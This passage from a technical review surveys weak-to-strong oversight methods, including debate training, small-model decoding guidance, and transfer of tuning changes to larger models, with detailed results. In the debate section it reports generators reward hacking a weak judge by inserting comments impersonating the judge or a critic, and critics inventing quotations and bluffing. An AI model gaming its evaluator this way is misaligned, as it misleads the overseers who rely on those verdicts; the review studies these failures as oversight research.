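Accuracy improved much less, by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. On chat preferences, the supervisor scored 48.8%, the student 50.2% and the ceiling 50.8%. All three scores are close to what guessing would achieve on a balanced two-option task, so a PGR of 70% means very little there.

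Most of the improvement also depended on combining several supervisors. With a single supervisor that had read one debate, the student scored at most 0.2 points higher than after plain fine-tuning on ordinary weak labels. Four supervisors trained on the same debate added little, which suggests that the variety of arguments mattered. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their weak and strong models were close in size.

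### Training the generator in a debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters themselves in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using DPO on reading questions with two options. The debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so this training taught them to argue rather than to produce better answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on competition-style mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker judge. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Training changed only the generator's weights. In the basic version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward, r, was the share of votes for "correct".

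In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so it rose whenever the generator's fell. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results, not to calculate either reward.

Without the critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the generator's accuracy remained near its peak.

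At its peak, accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The paper's headline figure is that the critic recovers 45% of the gap between the version without a critic and the model trained on correct answers. The original definition of PGR measures the gap from the weak supervisor's score instead. The judge solved 66.7% of these problems, so by that definition PGR is about 56% without the critic and 76% with it. The steadiness may matter more than the extra two points, because it makes the choice of when to stop training less important.

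The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the generator reply improved accuracy in this setting, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, as in preference tuning, led to exploitation sooner than showing it one.

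According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the generator more accurate, but that the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. The two studies differ in their models, the difficulty of the problems and how much the generator could reason before answering, so it is unclear which differences matter.

Studies that leave the strong model's weights fixed do not meet condition 1, and Lang and colleagues' classification tasks do not meet condition 3. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a generator on a weaker judge's verdicts and scored it independently, which largely satisfies conditions 1, 2, 4 and 5. However, people can check the answers in this experiment, so it meets only part of condition 3 and does not test condition 6.

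## Steering a large model's output with small models

Decoding guidance changes what the strong model writes without changing its weights, which most of the debate experiments also leave alone. One or more small models run alongside the large one and steer it during decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Its appeal is mostly practical, since tuning a very large model is expensive, and outsiders cannot tune a model at all if its owner keeps the weights private.

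### Why a tuned–untuned pair acts as a reward

Most of these methods use a small model in two versions, before and after tuning. Together the two versions define a reward. To derive it, recall that preference tuning maximises the average, over the answers that a model π writes, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_untuned(y|x))

Consider a model π* that multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

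π*(y|x) = π_untuned(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_untuned(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_untuned(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)). The average of the second logarithm over π's own answers is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. If tuning reaches π*, the reward equals β log[π_tuned(y|x)/π_untuned(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

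The log-ratio measures how much tuning changed an answer's probability, so it can be higher for an answer that the tuned model is less likely to write. For example, suppose tuning raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 3% and lowers that of answer B from 10% to 5%. With β = 1, A's reward exceeds B's by log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8, although the tuned model still writes B more often.

The equation also works in reverse. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for the reward defined by its own log-ratio, even if its developers never used a reward. The ratio therefore reflects everything that tuning changed, including mistakes, so it matches what an overseer wanted only as far as the tuning did.

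The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is the log-ratio, so a pair of small models can score an unfinished answer. Zhou and colleagues show that the running total estimates how good the finished answer will be. Strictly, the estimate assumes that the small tuned model will finish the answer, but in practice the large model does.

### Adjusting every token

Mitchell and colleagues use the ratio to imitate a large model that nobody has tuned, and call the method emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same rule under the name proxy-tuning. At every step, the software computes for each possible token

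π_large(token) × π_tuned(token) / π_untuned(token)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the small tuned model 0.8 and 0.2, and the small untuned model 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.6 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.96 and 0.4 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 1.12, gives guided probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14. If tuning had changed nothing in the small model, the large model's 0.6 and 0.4 would have stayed as they were.

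Rescaling at each token is an approximation, because the derivation applies to whole answers. An exact version would have to account for every way the answer might continue.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it cannot identify the right city. The large untuned model can identify the city but may give the year of birth instead. The small pair's ratio favours places over years, and the large model's probabilities then determine which place is chosen.

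Liu and colleagues tested the rule with the Llama 2 family. They guided the untuned 70-billion-parameter model with two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one untuned and one tuned. The tuned version was the chat model for instructions, mathematics and truthfulness, and a model with further training on Python for code.

| Test | Small tuned model | Large model, untuned | Large model, guided | Large model, tuned directly |
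|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA, free answers) | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Python functions (CodexEval) | 68.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Python problems from StackOverflow (DS-1000) | 53.6% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

On average across five measures of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and safety, guidance closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and the directly tuned one. That measure is more generous than the performance gap recovered (PGR), which starts from the small tuned model's score. On the mathematics problems, guidance closed 53% of the gap by Liu and colleagues' measure, but the PGR is (32.0 − 23.0)/(51.8 − 23.0), or 31%. On DS-1000 the PGR is negative because the guided model did worse than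 the small tuned model.

The untuned model scored low partly because its prompts contained no worked examples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on written answers, a Llama 2 model of the same size scored 56.5% on GSM8K with four solutions in its prompt, higher than either the guided or the directly tuned model here. Much of the gain from guidance in mathematics probably came from getting the model to answer step by step. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that guidance had its largest effect on tokens related to reasoning and style.

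They suggest that the results on code were weak because general pretraining on a larger scale may add little to a model that has already specialised, since the guided model can be regarded as the small code model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. The large model did benefit when they tuned the small model on the mathematics problems themselves. The small specialist scored 40.6%, the guided large model 53.9% and the directly tuned large model 67.9%.

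Mitchell and colleagues separated the two sources of ability more systematically by combining pretraining at one model size with tuning at another. Pretraining at a larger size mainly made answers more factual, while tuning at a larger size mainly made them more helpful, as judged by GPT-4. Guiding a large untuned model with two small models, one tuned and one untuned, achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality from using a large tuned model instead of a small one. The large model thus supplies most of the knowledge, and the small models shape how it responds.

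All three models must share a vocabulary, because the rule multiplies their probabilities token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models could then guide an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the combination consistently outperformed both the Llama model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

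### Choosing among the large model's own drafts

Weak-to-strong search, Zhou and colleagues' method, doesn't need a common vocabulary either, because the small pair only chooses among pieces of text that the large model has written and never alters the large model's probabilities. The method has three settings: the number of drafts to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each draft (K) and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

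1. The large model writes K continuations of L tokens for each of the W drafts.
2. The small tuned and untuned models each compute the log-probability of every extended draft. The difference is its score.
3. The software keeps the W drafts with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until all the surviving drafts are complete, and returns the one with the highest score.

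In a film review example, the large model extends each of two openings in two ways. The method keeps the continuations "like the fun story" and "liked the nice play", which score 5.1 and 4.7, and drops the two unfavourable ones. If the pair of small models uses different tokens from the large model, the software converts the draft to plain text and back. The method doesn't need the large model's probabilities, so it also works on a model that users can reach only through an online service.

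The best-known results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4-turbo compared each reply with one of its own, and the percentages below are win rates corrected for reply length. Zhou and colleagues used two pairs of guides with 7 billion parameters each. On their own, the tuned models zephyr-7b-beta and tulu-2-dpo-7b had win rates of 13.2% and 9.5%.

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N with the Zephyr pair | Search with the Zephyr pair | Search with the Tulu pair |
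|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 19.8% |

A model that won about a tenth of its comparisons could therefore improve one that won a third. The Tulu pair gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct its largest gain, even though tuning had raised the small model's own win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%. Proxy-tuning did little for these models, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. With the Zephyr pair, it lowered Llama-2-70b-chat's win rate from 16.2% to 15.5%.

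Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the same guide. The large model writes N complete answers, and the pair picks the one with the highest log-ratio. Zhou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of parallel samples, four for the largest models. Best-of-N achieved about 60% of the search's gain on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and almost 90% on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They report that the search was significantly better on the latter, but without the length correction the two win rates were 12.5% and 12.6%. On that model, having the pair choose repeatedly added very little to the benefit of having it choose once.

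As in label refinement, choosing among finished answers limits the effect of the guide's mistakes. If the large model writes a certain kind of bad answer with probability p and the guide chooses among N answers, that kind can make up at most N × p of the chosen answers, even if the guide always prefers it. With N = 16, a flaw in 0.1% of the large model's answers could appear in at most 1.6% of the chosen ones. The limit is weaker when the pair selects again after every chunk, and Zhou and colleagues warn that more candidates and shorter chunks can lead to overoptimisation.

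### Where the guides learned what to prefer

A small guide may be weak at answering questions and still reflect the preferences of a much stronger overseer. In two of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this overseer was a "gold" reward model that replaced human judgement. One gold model scored how positive a film review was, and the other scored summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers used these scores to generate preferences between pairs of texts, then used DPO to tune a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on those preferences. The tuned and untuned GPT-2 models then guided larger models, and the same gold models scored the results.

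Burns and colleagues also trained their weak supervisors on ground truth, but those supervisors remained worse at the task than the strong model could be. In the film-review task, the small model was better than the large one. The tuned GPT-2 scored about 4.6, while Llama-2-7b scored about 1.9 without selection. When GPT-2 guided the selection, with four drafts and four continuations of each, Llama-2-7b scored about 4.1, which closed most of the gap.

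The summarization results support Zhou and colleagues better. Most of the larger models wrote better summaries without guidance than the tuned GPT-2, yet GPT-2's guidance still raised Llama-2-7b's score from about 0.65 to 1.6, close to what direct tuning achieved. However, if the small model had learned to exploit a flaw in the gold model, this would have raised the test scores too, because the gold model also scored the test.

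In the AlpacaEval experiment, the tuned guide was zephyr-7b-beta, which got its preferences from GPT-4 through DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies from various models that GPT-4 had scored. The "untuned" model in the pair had already learned to follow instructions from example answers, so the log-ratio mostly isolates what GPT-4's scores added. The experiment thus used a small model to transfer GPT-4's preferences to other large models, and GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of GPT-4, judged the results.

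Zhou and colleagues also scored the replies with two separate reward models, and the search improved the scores from both. UltraRM-13b comes from the UltraFeedback project, so its scores add little evidence. Starling-RM-34B provides better evidence, but it also predicts preferences and does not check whether an answer is true. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their search would help on tasks with correct answers.

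### Tree search

*W2S-AlignTree*, presented by Ding, Wang and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, keeps the log-ratio but changes the search. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which stores partial drafts as branches of a tree and can return to one that looked mediocre at first, whereas Zhou and colleagues' procedure permanently discards a draft once others score higher.

In each round, the software picks a branch according to the best log-ratio found on it so far, the large model's probability for it, and how often the search has visited it. It gives extra weight to exploring where the large model is uncertain how to continue. The large model extends the chosen branch, the two small models score the new text, and the software passes the highest score back along the branch. After the last round, the small models rank the complete answers.

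Ding and colleagues used a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models to guide eight larger models on general instructions, and scored each with two reward models. Tree search scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues' simpler search won the other four, which all involved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper's headline result is a 15.9% increase in Llama-3-8B's reward-model score on summaries, from 1.89 to 2.19. This figure means little, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores would change the percentage without changing how the answers rank.

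Here too, the smaller model is sometimes the stronger one. On one of the two reward models, replies from four of the eight larger models scored lower than replies from the tuned 1-billion-parameter guide. The untuned Llama-3-8B scored −0.68 alone and −0.10 with guidance, while the guide scored 0.64.

### The same algebra for images

Image generators of the type called flow models begin with random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a network computes a velocity, which specifies how every number in the picture's internal representation should change next. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, published in September, guide a large flow model with a small pair by the rule

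v_guided = v_large + w (v_tuned − v_untuned)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. If the large model's velocity for one of these numbers is 0.5, the tuned model's is 0.9 and the untuned model's is 0.6, the guided velocity is 0.8 at w = 1 and 1.1 at w = 2.

This is the language-model rule in a different form. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by a ratio is the same as adding a difference of logarithms to its log-probabilities. The velocity depends linearly on the slope of the log-probability, with the same coefficients for all three models as long as they share an internal representation and a way of adding noise. The difference of logarithms therefore becomes a difference of velocities, and the factors that depend on the step cancel. The result is exact at a given noise level, but as with text, the small pair still has to substitute for a pair of the large model's size.

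Xie and colleagues guided the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with two versions of the 2.5-billion-parameter Medium model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The large model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Its score for positions alone rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The method also worked on video, where a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models guided a 14-billion-parameter model.

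But the small tuned model scored 0.93 on GenEval, higher than the large model it guided. It had been trained on rewards from the GenEval scoring program itself. As with the film reviews, the "weak" model was better at the task, and guidance gave the larger model some of that skill while preserving its picture quality. The method did better with a pair trained using PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images. In that test, the guided large model beat the small tuned one on three of four measures.

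As the guidance strength w increased, five of the six measured scores rose and then fell, with scores for taste and composition peaking when w was roughly 2 to 4. Beyond that, guidance from the PickScore pair produced garish colours, and guidance from the GenEval pair replaced the scenery with a plain white background. Someone who could not score the pictures independently would have difficulty choosing w.

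### Taking turns at reasoning

In *Allspark*, also from September 2026, Liang and colleagues have the small model communicate with the larger one in ordinary text instead of through a log-ratio. They start with two copies of the small model, which take turns extending one chain of reasoning. One copy stays frozen and writes the final answer. If the answer is correct, reinforcement learning makes the other copy's contributions more likely. This copy, which they call the teacher, therefore learns to write reasoning that helps a partner, and it never has to answer by itself. After training, they replace the frozen copy with a larger frozen model.

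The first experiment paired a Qwen3 teacher of 1.7 billion parameters with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion.

| Partner of the 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained small model | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Small model after ordinary reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Teacher trained to take turns | 96.1% | 82.8% |

Each column covers 128 questions, so with the trained teacher the larger model answered one fewer question correctly in mathematics and two more in reasoning, which is practically no change. Comparison with the other partners shows that training mainly prevented the harm that a weaker model does by interrupting. Liang and colleagues had also used these questions to choose which checkpoint of the teacher to keep.

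The larger experiment used the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and paired a teacher, Inkling-Small (276 billion parameters), with Inkling (975 billion). They attempted 96 puzzles three times each at four levels of reasoning effort. Inkling's best result was 78.1% alone and 81.6% with the teacher. In an earlier test with one attempt per puzzle, Inkling scored 75.0% alone, 66.7% with an untrained partner and 76.0% with a teacher from an earlier stage of training.

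The same teacher raised the score of Kimi K2.6, another developer's model, by 11.5 percentage points, and the score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra by 17.7 points at medium effort and 5.2 at full effort. These are the largest gains in the paper, but the comparison favoured the pairs. When a pair reached the limit on reasoning length, the software ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, whereas a model working alone had to stop reasoning in time by itself. Liang and colleagues report no results for these models with an untrained partner, so it is unclear how much the teacher's training contributed.

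Running two models also costs more. By the paper's estimates, an attempt with the teacher cost 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as Inkling alone at the same effort, and 21% more than Kimi alone. The fairest comparison is with a single model that reasons for longer. Inkling with the teacher scored 79.2% at the second-highest effort, for about 6.1 cents per attempt, while Inkling alone scored 78.1% at the highest effort, for 6.2 cents.

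A frozen partner can still pick up the teacher's mistakes. One programming task was to spell out the numbers from 0 to 99. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model passed all 200 tests on its own. When paired with the teacher, it adopted a faulty table of tens, and its program spelled 99 as "eighty-nine".

### Whether guidance is weak-to-strong generalisation

Zhou and colleagues call their search weak-to-strong generalisation because the small models improve the large one despite usually being weaker. That description is accurate for the AlpacaEval and summary results. It also fits Allspark's ARC-AGI-2 experiment, since Inkling-Small scored only 60.4% alone in the earlier test. A weak model can evidently contribute something that a stronger one does not produce alone.

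Burns and colleagues, however, used generalisation to mean that a strong model trained on flawed labels learns something better than the labels, whereas a frozen model learns nothing. Suppose half of a large model's drafts are good, and a guide shown one good and one bad draft picks the good one 60% of the time. Having the guide choose between two drafts then raises the share of good answers from 50% to 55%. The large model has not generalised from the guide's choices, and without the guide the share returns to 50%.

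Under guidance, the large model also cannot correct for mistakes in the guide's tuning, unlike a student that disregards its supervisor's errors. In the two-token example, the first token's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.86 whether that token is right or wrong. Another token can still remain more likely if the large model favours it strongly enough. Researchers have separately studied whether a strong model would correct for such mistakes when trained on the same signal, by training the log-ratio into the large model's weights.

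Steering the large model without training it helps an overseer because the large model cannot learn what the small models overrate, as generators did in the reinforcement-learning experiments with weak judges. But the small models must run for every answer, and the large model's own tendencies remain unchanged.

None of these methods meets condition 1, because the strong model's weights never change. Allspark comes closest to meeting the other conditions, since it scores final answers against verified solutions and reports how well the strong model performs alone.

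## Training a large model on the change that tuning made in a small one

Decoding guidance needs the small models for every answer because it doesn't change the large model's weights. Several groups have since used the same signal to train the large model, so that it can run without the small ones afterwards. They tune a small model, compare its probabilities before and after tuning, and adjust the large model's weights to produce a similar change.

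Training on the change differs from training on the small model's answers. Suppose the large model gives a good answer a probability of 10%, and tuning has raised the small model's probability for it from 2% to 4%. Copying the small model would lower the large model's probability to 4%, whereas copying the change would double it to 20%. The large model therefore learns whatever tuning changed, including any mistakes, without copying the small model's starting probability, which reflects its limited ability.

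### Weak-to-strong preference optimization

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, turned this idea into a loss. For a question x and an answer y from a fixed dataset, it is

(1/|y|) · [γ log(π_large(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) − log(π_tuned(y|x)/π_untuned(y|x))]²

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and π_start is the large model before this training. The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio is 1/γ times the small model's. With γ = 1, the answer in the example goes from 10% to 20%, and with γ = 0.5 it goes to 40%. The dataset doesn't need comparisons between answers, because the small pair supplies the verdict. Training worked even on replies that the original data marked as the worse of two.

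In the main experiment, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion, and both could already follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues tuned the small model with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, from 2.4% to 4.0%. Training the large model on this change raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while tuning it directly with DPO on UltraFeedback gave 39.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, the large model's length-corrected win rate rose from 30.7% to 47.0%, compared with 32.1% after DPO. Its accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed.

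Zhu and colleagues call this an amplification of the small model's alignment but do not explain it. The choice of γ may partly explain it. In a separate dialogue experiment they used γ = 0.1, which makes the target ten times the small model's change in log-probability. The small model's own improvement is also a poor predictor of how much the large model gains. DPO did not improve a 0.5-billion-parameter model, yet training the large model on the resulting change still brought it to 45.0% on Arena-Hard. The small model had apparently learned preferences that it lacked the capability to follow in its own responses.

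Some changes transfer less well. Using the difference between the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and its instruction-tuned version improved the 7-billion-parameter base model only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

### Scoring the large model's own answers

Zhu and colleagues train on a fixed set of answers, many of which the large model might never write. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes the answers itself. For each token, a teacher model gives its own probabilities, and training moves the model's probabilities closer to the teacher's. On-policy distillation still copies the teacher, but Liang and colleagues point to three methods from 2026 that transfer only what the small model learned.

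*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that copying a weaker teacher can make a stronger student worse. Before distillation, the 7-billion-parameter student, R1-Distill-7B, solved 56.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, solved 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

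Their alternative, Direct-OPD, rewards the student with the log-ratio between JustRL-1.5B and the model from which its developers had trained it. Training maximises the average, over the student's own answers, of

log(π_tuned(y|x)/π_untuned(y|x)) − α log(π_large(y|x)/π_start(y|x))

This is the objective of preference tuning with the log-ratio as the reward. Its optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by the small pair's ratio raised to the power 1/α, then rescales. In practice, the software uses each token's own log-ratio as its reward and ignores the token's effect on later tokens.

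With Direct-OPD, R1-Distill-7B rose to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which also started above the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Qwen3-1.7B, which started slightly below the teacher, gained the most, rising from 48.3% to 58.3%.

Feng and colleagues also compared Direct-OPD with applying reinforcement learning directly to the large model. In their set-up, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 graphics processors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B. Transferring the small model's change to the large one took about four more hours on eight processors. When the small model had trained for at least 600 steps, R1-Distill-7B did better after the transfer than after direct reinforcement learning of similar duration. With a pair of Qwen3 models, the transfer only matched direct training.

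Pushing the log-ratio reward too far can lower accuracy. Training on the first 2,000 or so tokens of each answer gave Qwen3-1.7B an average of 48.8% on two years of AIME problems, while training on 6,000 tokens gave 45.6%, even though it moved the student further towards the small model's change. Feng and colleagues suspect that late in a long answer, the text is so unlike what the small models would write that their log-ratio becomes unreliable. A higher average reward also did not reliably go with higher accuracy, and the best α differed from pair to pair. They found these patterns by measuring accuracy on the same AIME problems they used for their results, which an overseer without the answers could not do. Such an overseer could still apply a rule they propose, which adjusts α using only the sign of the average log-ratio.

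*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* describes a closely related method, W2S-OPD. It uses the proxy-tuning rule to build a guided version of the large model, raising the small pair's ratio to a power w that sets the strength of the change. The large model then generates answers and learns to match the guided version on them. For any given beginning of an answer, the target is the same as Direct-OPD's optimum with w = 1/α. The main novelty is the choice of pairs. One pair is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after and before reinforcement learning, as in Direct-OPD. Another is two ordinary models of different sizes, and a third is one model given either a correct or a wrong hint. The large model was always an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions.

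| Pair of small models | Better one alone | Large model before | Large model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| 4B and 0.6B, no further tuning | 14.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| 4B with a correct and with a wrong hint | 14.9% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

Ordinary on-policy distillation from the tuned 4-billion-parameter model gave 46.5%, about five points less than transferring the change. On programming, W2S-OPD raised the large model from 57.6% to 60.9%, just short of the small expert's 61.5%. The paper compares the method with forms of imitation, not with reinforcement learning on the large model.

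In an analysis of individual tokens, planning made up 8.6% of the tokens in a sample of solutions but 15.7% of those that the tuned pair favoured most strongly, while the share for carrying out the plan fell from 40.7% to 24.0%. Reinforcement learning had probably taught the small model a good deal about organising a solution, and a larger model could combine that with its own knowledge.

### Using the change to speed up reinforcement learning

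Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the small pair a smaller role. The large model writes answers, a program checks them, and reinforcement learning computes a gradient g, the direction in which to shift the model's next-token scores to make correct answers more likely. On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD) then enlarges the part of g that lies along the small model's change. If d is the direction of that change, scaled to length 1, training uses

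g + λ(d·g)d

With the researchers' default of λ = 0.5, a component of 0.2 along d becomes 0.3, and components at right angles to d stay the same. A component of −0.2 becomes −0.3, so training moves away from the small model's change faster where the checked answers contradict it. The researchers phase in this second effect gradually because the large model's early answers are a less reliable guide.

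The new gradient is zero only where the old gradient is zero. So in theory, the pair of small models affects how fast the large model learns, but not which answers are rewarded in training.

The table compares OPRD with reinforcement learning alone, with copying the small model, and with a combination of the two. The scores after training are averages of measurements taken at five points during each run, so they depend on how fast the model learned as well as the final level it reached.

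| Task (small → large model) | Small tuned model | Large model at start | Reinforcement learning alone | Copying | Both | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4B → 8B) | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| Logic and other puzzles (4B → 8B) | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Programming (8B → 14B) | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tasks with tools (3B → 7B) | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |

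In every row, the large model scored well below the small one before training, so the teacher was weak only in size. The same is true of the pair with which W2S-OPD got its best result in mathematics.

Park and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on three of these tasks, with the settings from the original papers. The averages were 37.8 for Direct-OPD, 45.4 for reinforcement learning alone, 49.2 for W2S-OPD and 60.8 for OPRD. This ranking partly reflects how much each method has to work with, since only OPRD and reinforcement learning use information about whether the large model's own answers are correct. Direct-OPD's low average doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Feng and colleagues, who used different models and much longer runs of reinforcement learning.

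### Where the small model's improvement came from

In the 2023 experiment, the small model's mistakes stood in for a human overseer's. In most of these later experiments, the small model passes on a signal from a more reliable source. Feng and colleagues, Park and colleagues and the main W2S-OPD experiment all used small models trained with rewards for verified answers. Zhu and colleagues' small model was trained on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4, a far more capable model.

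A developer with verified answers can therefore save compute by running the heavy stage of training on a small model and transferring the result to a large one, as Feng and colleagues set out to do. This shows that a good signal can be passed on with little compute, but it leaves open whether a poor overseer is good enough.

In OPRD, a small model that solved only 29% of one set of logic puzzles helped a large model reach about 88%. The small model's accuracy did not limit the large model's, because a program checked the large model's answers throughout.

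Two experiments relied on neither verified answers nor a stronger model's preferences. In W2S-OPD, the pair of models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters had no special tuning, and both were worse than the student. The student improved on all four competitions, though nearly half of its average gain came from one of them. But the pair includes no overseer whose judgement could be wrong. A human equivalent would need the next-token probabilities of a more skilled and a less skilled person, which nobody can record.

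In the other experiment, on dialogue, Zhu and colleagues tuned the small model on people's preferences between replies. The large model trained on the resulting change did better than one trained directly on the preferences with DPO. This experiment comes closer to human oversight, but people can judge everyday replies fairly well, and the final scores came from GPT-4o-mini, not from ground truth.

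The theory gives little reason to expect the large model to correct an unreliable overseer's errors. At the optimum, Direct-OPD has the same effect as tuning the large model on the small model's original reward, with a penalty of αβ in place of β. In the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, direct tuning with β = 0.1 raised that answer's share from 10% to 99.8%. Tuning the small model with β = 1 and transferring the change with α = 0.1 would therefore give the same result. Feng and colleagues kept α between 0.5 and 2.5, so the effect would be milder in their set-up.

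Park and colleagues encountered a harmless version of this problem. On one puzzle, the main change reinforcement learning made in the small model was to shorten its answers considerably. OPRD trained the large model to shorten its answers too, and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%, below that of reinforcement learning alone. They then measured the small model's change from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening had happened, and the large model reached 89.5%. They could detect the problem because they knew the correct answers.

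### Turning the method into a test of oversight

The same methods would test oversight if the small model's tuning came from an overseer who really was unreliable. The experiment could run as follows:

1. The researchers choose problems with known answers that the large model, when prompted, solves more often than the overseers do. They set the answers aside.
2. The small model writes pairs of answers, and the overseers pick the better one in each pair. The overseers could be people with a minute for each decision, or the small model judging its own work.
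3. The researchers tune the small model on these judgements alone. They choose its settings and checkpoint by how well it predicts judgements that they held back.
4. They train the large model on the small model's change, again without using the known answers. With OPRD, the overseers' verdicts would also have to replace the program that checks the large model's answers.
5. They score the large model on the known answers. They compare it with the overseers, the tuned small model, the prompted large model and a large model trained on correct answers.

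It would also help to train another copy of the large model directly on the same judgements. If the copy trained through the small model did better, the small model would have filtered out some of the overseers' errors, perhaps because it was too limited to learn them. If that copy did worse, the small model would have added errors of its own. The overseers should also judge the large model's wrong answers before and after training, to see whether those answers have become more convincing.

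All four methods meet condition 1, and the experiments on mathematics and programming also meet condition 4. The experiments fail condition 2 whenever the small model learned from verified answers or from GPT-4. The pair of models that differ only in size avoids this failure because it has no overseer. People can check the answers in all of these tasks, so the experiments meet at most half of condition 3 and do not test condition 6.

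## Extrapolating from a weaker version of the same model

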